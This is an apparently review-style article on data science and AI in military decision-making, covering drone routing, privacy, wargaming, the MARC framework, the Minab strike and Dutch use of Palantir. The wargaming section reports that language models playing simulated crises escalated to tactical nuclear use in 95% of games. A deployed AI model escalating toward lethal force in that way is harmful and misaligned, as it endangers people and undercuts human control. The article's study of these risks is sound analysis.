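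When objectives conflict, there is usually no single best route. A route is Pareto optimal if no other route improves on it in one respect without being worse in another. There may be many such routes, and the choice among them depends on the mission and the drone. An urgent rescue justifies more danger than a routine transport flight, and a small quadcopter is easier to risk than a large, expensive drone.

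Quadt and colleagues found that 69 of the 76 papers fixed these preferences before the computer searched for a route. Of those 69, 54 used a weighted sum, which multiplies each objective by a weight and adds up the results. Another five used a mathematically equivalent method from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by collecting rewards.

A weighted sum is simple, but it can miss good compromises. Suppose that one route is 100 km long with a 30% risk of detection, a second is 200 km with a 10% risk, and a third is 160 km with a 22% risk. The distances are much larger numbers than the probabilities and would dominate the sum, so both objectives first have to be put on a scale from 0 to 1, which only 19% of the literature did. On that scale, where lower is better, the first route scores 0 for distance and 1 for risk, the second 1 and 0, and the third 0.6 and 0.6. If the weights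 add up to 1, the third route always totals 0.6, while at least one of the other two totals 0.5 or less. No choice of weights will therefore select the third route, although many planners might prefer it.

One alternative is to set a limit on one objective and minimise the other. The shortest route with a risk of at most 25% is the 160 km one, and a planner can find the other trade-offs by moving the limit. The drawback is computing time, because adding a limit turns the easy shortest-route problem into one with no known fast exact method for large networks.

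The review's most damaging finding is that researchers rarely consulted the people who are supposed to use these systems. In 50 of the papers, the researchers assumed that they knew the decision-maker's preferences, and in another 15 they tried a few arbitrary examples. In one paper, the researchers asked real experts for their preferences but did not check whether the experts liked the resulting route best. For the only interactive method, in which the user steers the search as it runs, the method's own author played the user. Quadt and colleagues excluded papers with less than about one citation a year, so these figures describe the better-known research.

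An outside group has since made progress on the interactive approach. *Interactive biobjective optimization algorithms* (2025) describes a method that balances distance against radar detection by having the user choose between pairs of routes. The method came close to the preferred route after a few comparisons, but the tests used mathematical functions in place of real users, and a person under pressure may choose less consistently.

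### More information than analysts can use

Intelligence staff also have too many options to choose from, in the form of reports and sensor data. Horlings, Lindelauf and Rietjens reviewed research from business, psychology and communication science to explain why more data can lead to worse decisions. They define information overload as having more information to process than one has the capacity for. More information makes decisions more accurate up to a point, after which accuracy falls, so a graph of accuracy against information load looks like an upside-down U.

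Horlings, Lindelauf and Rietjens attribute overload to people, practices and tools. Analysts and their managers may know too little statistics to judge an algorithm's output. Organisations collect data faster than they can analyse it, and store it in ways that make it hard to find or combine. Software can help by filtering reports, proposing alternative explanations or drawing maps and timelines, which would let analysts handle more information before becoming overloaded. But the researchers warn against treating overload as a software problem, because new tools achieve little if the data are badly organised or analysts do not trust the tools. They also note that most of the proposed uses of AI were not yet operational.

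The chapter gives a sensible account of why buying software so often disappoints, but it is less useful as a guide to how much information is too much. The curve's horizontal axis shows the load people experience, not the number of reports, and the chapter has no measurements of analysts at work, so an agency could not use it to find out which side of the peak it is on.

### Privacy against performance

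If an agency wants more data, much of it will be about people of no interest to it. Timmermans and Lindelauf examine the resulting conflict between privacy and the performance of algorithms. They plot performance against privacy on a graph. Using no algorithm gives complete privacy and no performance, ignoring privacy gives the reverse, and technical safeguards lie in between.

Removing names is a weak safeguard. In 2006 Netflix published more than 100 million film ratings by almost half a million users, replacing their names with random numbers. Researchers at the University of Texas soon showed how to identify people in the data. A stronger method, k-anonymity, makes each person's record indistinguishable from those of at least k − 1 others. But if everyone in such a group has the same disease, anyone who can place a person in the group learns the diagnosis.

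Timmermans and Lindelauf are most interested in differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can change the result of an analysis. In a simple example, each person in a survey flips a coin. Those who get heads answer truthfully, and those who get tails flip again and answer yes for heads and no for tails. Someone whose true answer is yes says yes three-quarters of the time, and someone whose true answer is no says yes a quarter of the time, so a single answer proves little. The analyst can still estimate that if 30% say yes, the true share is about 10%. More random answers would give more privacy but a less precise estimate, which is why they compare the method to a tuning knob.

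Differential privacy's adjustable privacy setting is less helpful for one of the chapter's examples of performance, finding potential targets in a large dataset. The method works well for estimating patterns or training a model, because those results should hardly depend on any one person, but naming a suspect depends on that person's record.

Law and public opinion then determine the minimum level of privacy. Timmermans and Lindelauf suggest that the Dutch ministry should normally set its minimum above that of Dutch society, because the ministry has a monopoly on force, but might lower it when national security is under threat. They expect China and Russia to accept much less privacy, and they call the performance the Netherlands gives up by comparison an opportunity cost. The positions on their graph are illustrative rather than measured, so the amount of performance lost is unknown.

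It may also be smaller than they imply. They argue that more privacy never improves an algorithm's performance, but an organisation's performance depends on more than its algorithms. By the reasoning of Horlings, Lindelauf and Rietjens in the same book, an agency that already has more data than it can process might lose little from a limit on collection, and could even make better decisions.

The chapter includes one real Dutch case. At the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, the army's Land Information Manoeuvre Centre experimented with collecting and analysing data about action groups. The defence minister shut the experiment down after the media questioned its legitimacy and politicians debated it.

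### Language models in wargames

In June 2024 Meerveld and Lindelauf published *Data Science in Military Decision-Making: Foci and Gaps*, which describes where research in this field concentrates and what it neglects. Meerveld has since studied the use of data science in wargames, in which players act out a conflict to explore how people make decisions. Good wargames require specialists, who are scarce. In *Effective and responsible use of large language models in strategic wargaming* (2026), Meerveld and his co-authors tested whether language models could take over some of the writing.

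The researchers worked with wargaming experts to compare human-written and model-generated texts for tasks at several stages of preparing and running a game. With minimal training, the model matched or surpassed human quality in every task where a comparison was possible. This is good evidence that a model can save specialists time, but weaker evidence that the resulting games are as good, because players can still learn the wrong lesson from a well-written scenario.

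Meerveld and his co-authors deliberately did not use the model as a player, a role in which its record is worse. For *Human vs. Machine*, Jacquelyn Schneider, Harold Trinkunas and others had 107 national security experts play a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and found that language models behaved differently from the human teams. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, discuss a more extreme result from Kenneth Payne of King's College London, who simulated crises between three leading models. Tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95% of the games. A biased scenario could also mislead human players, but they and the organisers have a chance to notice and correct it.

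NATO is still at the trial stage too. Its Joint Warfare Centre in Norway held its first AI-enabled wargame experiment on 28 November 2025, according to the centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025). Unlike Meerveld, the organisers used AI in all aspects of the game at once, to test whether people and language models can work together well enough for the centre's training and planning.

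## The case for military AI and the conditions for its responsible use, 2023 to 2026

Meerveld, Lindelauf and colleagues (2023) make a moral argument for military AI in *The irresponsibility of not using AI in the military*. They object that the ethical debate is mostly about lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), which select and attack targets without further human action. They divide the subject into four quadrants: human strengths, human weaknesses, machine strengths and machine weaknesses. They write that most of the literature looks at machine weaknesses, and only at the end of the process, when a weapon engages a target. They want researchers to consider all four quadrants at every stage of the planning that comes before.

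They defend decision support that stays under human control, not lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), which they describe as generally considered illegal and immoral. That description overstates the agreement, since governments were still discussing such weapons in a UN expert group in 2025.

### From human weakness to a duty to use AI

They mean planning with the military decision-making process (MDMP), the US Army's seven-step method. A staff receives a mission, analyses it, develops possible courses of action, analyses them, compares them, obtains the commander's approval for one, and issues the orders.

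Staff officers make many of the products for these steps by hand. Meerveld and colleagues argue that this makes the process prone to bias and slow. For example, aviators who start with a list of good battle positions may anchor on it and overlook better ones. Time pressure and growing volumes of data make such errors more likely. Slowness is also dangerous because the opponent is making decisions too. AI can process more data in less time, so a force that ignores it may expose civilians and its own personnel to avoidable risks. Meerveld and colleagues conclude that not using AI would therefore be irresponsible and unethical. Their argument is consequentialist, since they judge the choice by its results.

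Meerveld and colleagues describe software that can analyse terrain to improve a commander's options and predict the enemy's most likely plan. It can speed up target system analysis, the months-long work of finding the parts of an enemy's system most worth attacking, by recognising objects in satellite images and predicting where troops will be. Armed forces already use autonomous technologies to help choose weapons and estimate collateral damage. AI can help wargame players understand an adversary's view, summarise long texts, predict engine failures, and detect from brain signals that a decision-maker's mind is wandering. The researchers also suggest borrowing algorithms that route ships around bad weather or select sports teams.

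This range is the best part of the argument, because an air force can use a program that predicts engine failures without first settling the debate about autonomous weapons. But Meerveld and colleagues also claim that every step of the MDMP lends itself to automation. They give no example for approval, the step in which the commander decides, and their own commitment to human control is a reason not to automate it.

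More importantly, they offer no measured comparison of staffs with and without AI. Some of the evidence they cite is also weaker than they suggest. They write that automating the "analysis of competing hypotheses", in which an analyst scores each piece of evidence against several rival explanations, can prevent confirmation bias. They cite an experiment by Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in which 50 intelligence analysts did a task with or without the technique. The results on confirmation bias were mixed, and the technique may have increased errors. The analysts worked by hand, so an automated version might do better, but the experiment gives little reason to expect that.

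Meerveld and colleagues are right that people under pressure make predictable mistakes. But a duty to use AI follows only if staffs with AI make better decisions overall, even counting any new mistakes the software introduces. Without that evidence, their argument supports a duty to test AI and to use it where the tests go well. In their last sentence they condemn only "ignoring" what AI can do, which is close to this weaker claim, but their title makes a stronger one. Meerveld's later wargaming study did compare people with a language model, but it measured the quality of texts, not decisions.

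### Automation bias and speed

Meerveld and colleagues acknowledge that machines are biased too. A learning system needs assumptions to make predictions about new cases, and its training data contain the mistakes of past human decisions. The paper does not discuss automation bias, people's tendency to accept a computer's output too readily. This bias does not fit neatly into any of the four quadrants, because it is a weakness of people and machines working together.

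In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) write that a common objection to decision support is that it worsens such biases. They also report concerns that these systems could harm more civilians, weaken human control and undermine strategic thinking. They agree with half of the 2023 argument. They complain that most discussions of "AI" are too vague to be useful and name Meerveld and Lindelauf's work as an exception, but they consider many questions about the responsible use of decision support still open.

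Speed can make automation bias worse. In a hypothetical example, a team has 1,000 minutes to review 100 proposed targets, of which 10 are wrong. With ten minutes for each, it catches eight of the errors and approves two wrong targets. Software then proposes 1,000 targets in the same time, and only 5% of them are wrong. The reviewers now have one minute for each and catch half of the 50 errors, so they approve 25 wrong targets. The error rate among proposals has halved, but the share of wrong targets among those approved has risen from 2.2% to 2.6%, and the number of wrong targets approved is more than twelve times as high. A test of the software alone would detect the improvement in the proposals but miss the increase in wrongly approved targets.

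Meerveld and colleagues want militaries to decide faster than their opponents, but if both sides speed up, neither gains much and both have less time to think.

Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, makes a more basic objection. In *Death Machines* (2018) she criticised treating war as a technical problem and its ethics as a kind of calculation. She has since argued that people who work inside a fast, largely automated system have little room for moral judgement. On this view, a process that kills fewer people by mistake could still be wrong if nobody really deliberates about the killing. A consequentialist would answer that reducing mistakes matters more to potential victims than deliberation does.

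Meerveld and colleagues reply to such worries that humans stay in control. They want leaders to know how a system was designed, what its output is based on, which tasks suit automation and how to deal with technical errors. People would still handle highly complex tasks. This is a good answer to the fear of machines acting alone, but it answers Schwarz only if the people in control have enough time and information to disagree with the machine's output.

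Other critics have also shifted their attention from lethal autonomous weapons to decision support systems. Marta Bo of the Asser Institute and Jessica Dorsey of Utrecht University warned of a "silent revolution" in how armed forces make decisions, according to the Asser Institute's *Scholars warn for silent revolution in warfare driven by AI-powered decision systems* (2025). Like Meerveld and colleagues, they think these systems deserve attention, but they are much more worried about how armed forces are using them.

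### The school in Minab

A strike on a school in Minab, Iran, killed about 120 children during the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes the wider campaign, in which the American company Palantir's AI-enabled Maven system helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

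Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Claude, Anthropic's language model. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026).

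The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, so it is unclear whether any software proposed the school as a target, how old the information was, who received the warnings, and how long anyone spent reviewing the strike. NPO Radio 1's *AI speelt steeds grotere rol in oorlogen* attributes what is apparently the same strike to an Israeli missile, whereas the Pentagon's inquiry and comments by US officials point to an American one.

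The case does not refute Meerveld and colleagues. If the cause was an old record that nobody had checked, software that compared it with recent images might have saved the children. If officers trusted the system's output too much, the strike is an example of the bias that the 2023 paper leaves out. In either case, if Amodei's description applies to this strike, having a human make the final decision was not enough. That safeguard depends on what the person knows and whether they have time to question it.

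Roos Boer of the peace organisation PAX told NPO Radio 1 that AI, unlike people, cannot reflect on ethics. She wants to keep autonomous weapons from using force against people. That limit would not cover a system like Maven if a person approves the targets it proposes.

### Seventy-five contexts

By 2025 Meerveld and Lindelauf had moved from whether to use AI to the conditions for using it well. NATO's principles of responsible use, such as lawfulness, accountability, explainability and bias mitigation, are too general for an officer to apply directly in a particular operation. Meerveld, Lindelauf and others proposed the Military AI Responsibility Contextualisation (MARC) framework in *Operationalising responsible AI in the military domain* (2025) to help make them specific enough to use. *Context is Everything*, a policy note Meerveld and Lindelauf released in May 2025, explains the framework,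 which sorts military operations along three dimensions.

| Dimension | Categories |
|---|---|
| Domain | Land, sea, air, space, cyberspace |
| Type of operation | Offensive kinetic, offensive non-kinetic, defensive kinetic, defensive non-kinetic, service and support |
| Phase of conflict | Peace, grey zone, high-intensity warfare |

Kinetic operations use physical force, and the grey zone covers hostile acts short of war. Combining five domains, five types of operation and three phases gives 75 contexts.

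Meerveld and Lindelauf give the example of transparency at sea and in space. A mine-hunting underwater vehicle has noisy data and may need to act at once, so its operators need a measure of the system's confidence and a fail-safe. Satellites follow more predictable orbits, and a decision about avoiding a collision usually takes hours or days, so experts have time to audit the calculation before and after the manoeuvre.

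Another example is the defence of a power grid against hackers, a defensive non-kinetic operation in cyberspace and the grey zone. The defender is an autonomous cyber agent, a program that watches for intrusions and responds by itself, for instance by disconnecting an infected computer from the network. Because people often cannot supervise every action in a cyber operation, Meerveld and Lindelauf want humans to exercise control mainly in advance, by designing and testing the agent so that it behaves predictably, and afterwards, by tracing what it did. Its responses should be proportionate, because a clumsy one could escalate tensions, violate another country's sovereignty or disrupt services for civilians. Meerveld and Lindelauf also want the armed forces to work openly with civilian agencies.

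These requirements are sensible, but an engineer could not build an agent from them. If the agent finds an intruder in a computer that controls a hospital's electricity, isolating the computer stops the intruder but might cut the power. A usable rule could let the agent isolate office computers by itself, require the grid operator's permission before it isolates a computer that controls supply, and forbid it to touch anything outside the grid. People still have to write such a rule themselves, though MARC can help them notice that they need one.

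A full set of guidance would need 450 entries, one for each of NATO's six principles in each of the 75 contexts. Meerveld and Lindelauf accept that the boundaries between contexts are often unclear and suggest combining contexts when an operation falls into several. An operation on land, in the air and in cyberspace that includes both attack and support, and that might turn from a grey-zone conflict into a war, involves 12 contexts (3 × 2 × 2). The rules could also depend on whether an intrusion is routine espionage or the start of a war, which the defenders of the grid may not know.

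The three dimensions also leave out what the software does. A program that plans the route of an air raid and one that selects its targets would share a context, although their errors have very different consequences. Wood and colleagues instead sort military AI by type of system and mostly set context aside, and they treat the 2025 MARC paper as a complement to their own work. Rules that an officer could apply would probably need to cover both context and type of system.

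Meerveld and Lindelauf illustrate the framework with brief examples involving cyber agents, deepfake detection and drone swarms, but do not report testing it. In a simple trial, two groups of planners could work through the same scenarios, one with guidance based on MARC and the other with only NATO's principles. If the planners with MARC did not agree more often than the other group about which context applied and what it required, the framework would not be reducing the uncertainty it is meant to address.

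### Learning from incidents and dialogues

Meerveld and Lindelauf propose two ways to add practical guidance to the contexts. One is a database of AI incidents, similar to aviation's records of accidents and near misses. Armed forces would classify each failure by seriousness, from a minor sensor error to a lethal weapon misfiring, and link it to the context in which it happened. Planners could then look for patterns and use past failures in training. Meerveld and Lindelauf suggest mandatory reporting along the lines of the EU's AI Act.

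The proposed database is probably their most useful idea, because it would collect the evidence that the 2023 argument lacks. Secrecy is the main obstacle. A helpful entry on Minab would include what the software recommended, how old the data was and how much time was spent on review, but none of this had been published nine months after the war began. Allies might report more frankly to a database shared only among themselves, but outsiders could not check it.

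The other proposal is a series of structured dialogues based on "guidance ethics", a method from Peter-Paul Verbeek and Daniël Tijink. Military operators and planners, engineers, ethicists, lawyers and policymakers first describe the operation in MARC's terms, then discuss which values are at stake and propose courses of action. These proposals go into an online MARC repository, where later groups can revise them.

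Bringing operators and lawyers together before a crisis is a good idea, especially for a case like the hospital's electricity. But Meerveld and Lindelauf do not explain what happens when the participants disagree. They also do not list civilians who live where the operations take place, although those people have the most to lose from a bad rule.

### The Global Commission's report

Meerveld and Lindelauf wrote their note for the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (GC REAIM), which the Dutch government launched in 2023. The commission published its main report, *Responsible by Design*, in September 2025. Lindelauf was one of the 31 members of the commission's expert advisory group. The chair, Byung-se Yun, and the 17 commissioners are solely responsible for the text, and they state that it does not necessarily reflect the experts' views. *Responsible by Design* cites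 the MARC note where it describes how military activities vary by domain and phase of conflict.

The commissioners agree with Meerveld and Lindelauf that people cannot settle questions about human control in the abstract and that general principles need translating into practical guidelines. They want developers to build legal and ethical requirements into systems from the start and armed forces to maintain them throughout each system's life. Their three guiding principles require compliance with international law, systematic design and testing that leaves humans responsible for all critical decisions, and training that enables people to make informed judgements.

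The commissioners write that armed forces can realise AI's opportunities only if they deal with its risks. The emphasis was different in the 2023 paper, where Meerveld and colleagues wrote that reducing the risks is useless without also examining the opportunities.

The commissioners also recommend that the decision to authorise nuclear weapons stay under human control in every context. One commissioner, Kenneth Payne, ran the simulated crises in which language models often used tactical nuclear weapons. The commissioners want agreement on human control "at a legally binding level", but also allow governments to pursue it through national policy declarations, which are usually not binding. Their other recommendations include national policies on testing and human responsibility, a permanent international dialogue, and a network of experts to help countries with less capacity.

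A fixed rule like this is a useful addition to MARC, because if every requirement depends on context, a commander under pressure can always argue that the current situation is an exception.

### Dutch adoption and American software

Lindelauf has discussed military AI several times on *De Strateeg*, a programme that the Dutch station BNR makes with HCSS, the think tank that also served as the commission's secretariat. According to HCSS's *Strategische Vragen*, he and Jeroen van den Hoven, a Delft ethicist and one of the commissioners, talked in December 2024 about who is responsible when an AI-controlled drone hits the wrong target.

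Lindelauf returned on 22 and 29 November 2026 with Paul Verhagen, a specialist in technology and geopolitics at HCSS. In *Hoe AI de spelregels van oorlog en onze samenleving verandert* (2026), de Cuijper reports Verhagen's view that the digital world is breaking up into rival American, Chinese and European blocs. Her account of the second broadcast, *Hoe kwetsbaar zijn we door de ontwikkelingen van AI?* (2026), credits "experts" with the view that the Dutch armed forces are ahead in adopting AI and using it in operations. Lindelauf may well agree, but these are not his words. She also writes that Europe has enough expertise for a larger role in military AI, but that its dependence on American technology remains a weakness. The greatest challenge may be the digital infrastructure that both society and the armed forces rely on.

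The claim of a Dutch lead is hard to judge without knowing which countries were compared and how adoption was measured. In 2024 Heineken-van Dooren and Lindelauf wrote that most Dutch defence AI was still in research or development. The ministry has since disclosed that it relies on Palantir for decision support, so part of any lead may come from American technology on which the country depends.

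State secretary Boswijk explained this reliance in a June 2026 letter to parliament, published by the Dutch defence ministry (Defensie, 2026). He called AI decision support an operational necessity, a stronger claim than Meerveld and colleagues' evidence from 2023 would support. The ministry will keep using Palantir while it works towards a European replacement, and it is talking to Germany, France, the United Kingdom and Norway about developing one together. It expects the basic system to be ready in mid-2028 and will then phase Palantir out.

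That schedule looks optimistic. In June the ministry was still researching European alternatives and working out the cost. European defence officials put the continent's cloud and AI technology eight to ten years behind American systems, according to IO+'s *EU wants to exclude U.S. tech. Defense warns of risks* (2026). These officials had a reason to stress the gap because they were arguing against a rapid switch, but even a gap half as long would last beyond 2028.

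Until then, Boswijk promises to use Palantir responsibly, with three safeguards. Only screened Palantir employees with Dutch nationality can access the network. The data stay in the Netherlands in the ministry's own private cloud. Palantir's staff take no part in operations or exercises and see only metadata, such as usage statistics. These are reasonable protections against foreign access to Dutch data, but the letter includes no safeguards against outdated intelligence or an officer who trusts the software too much.
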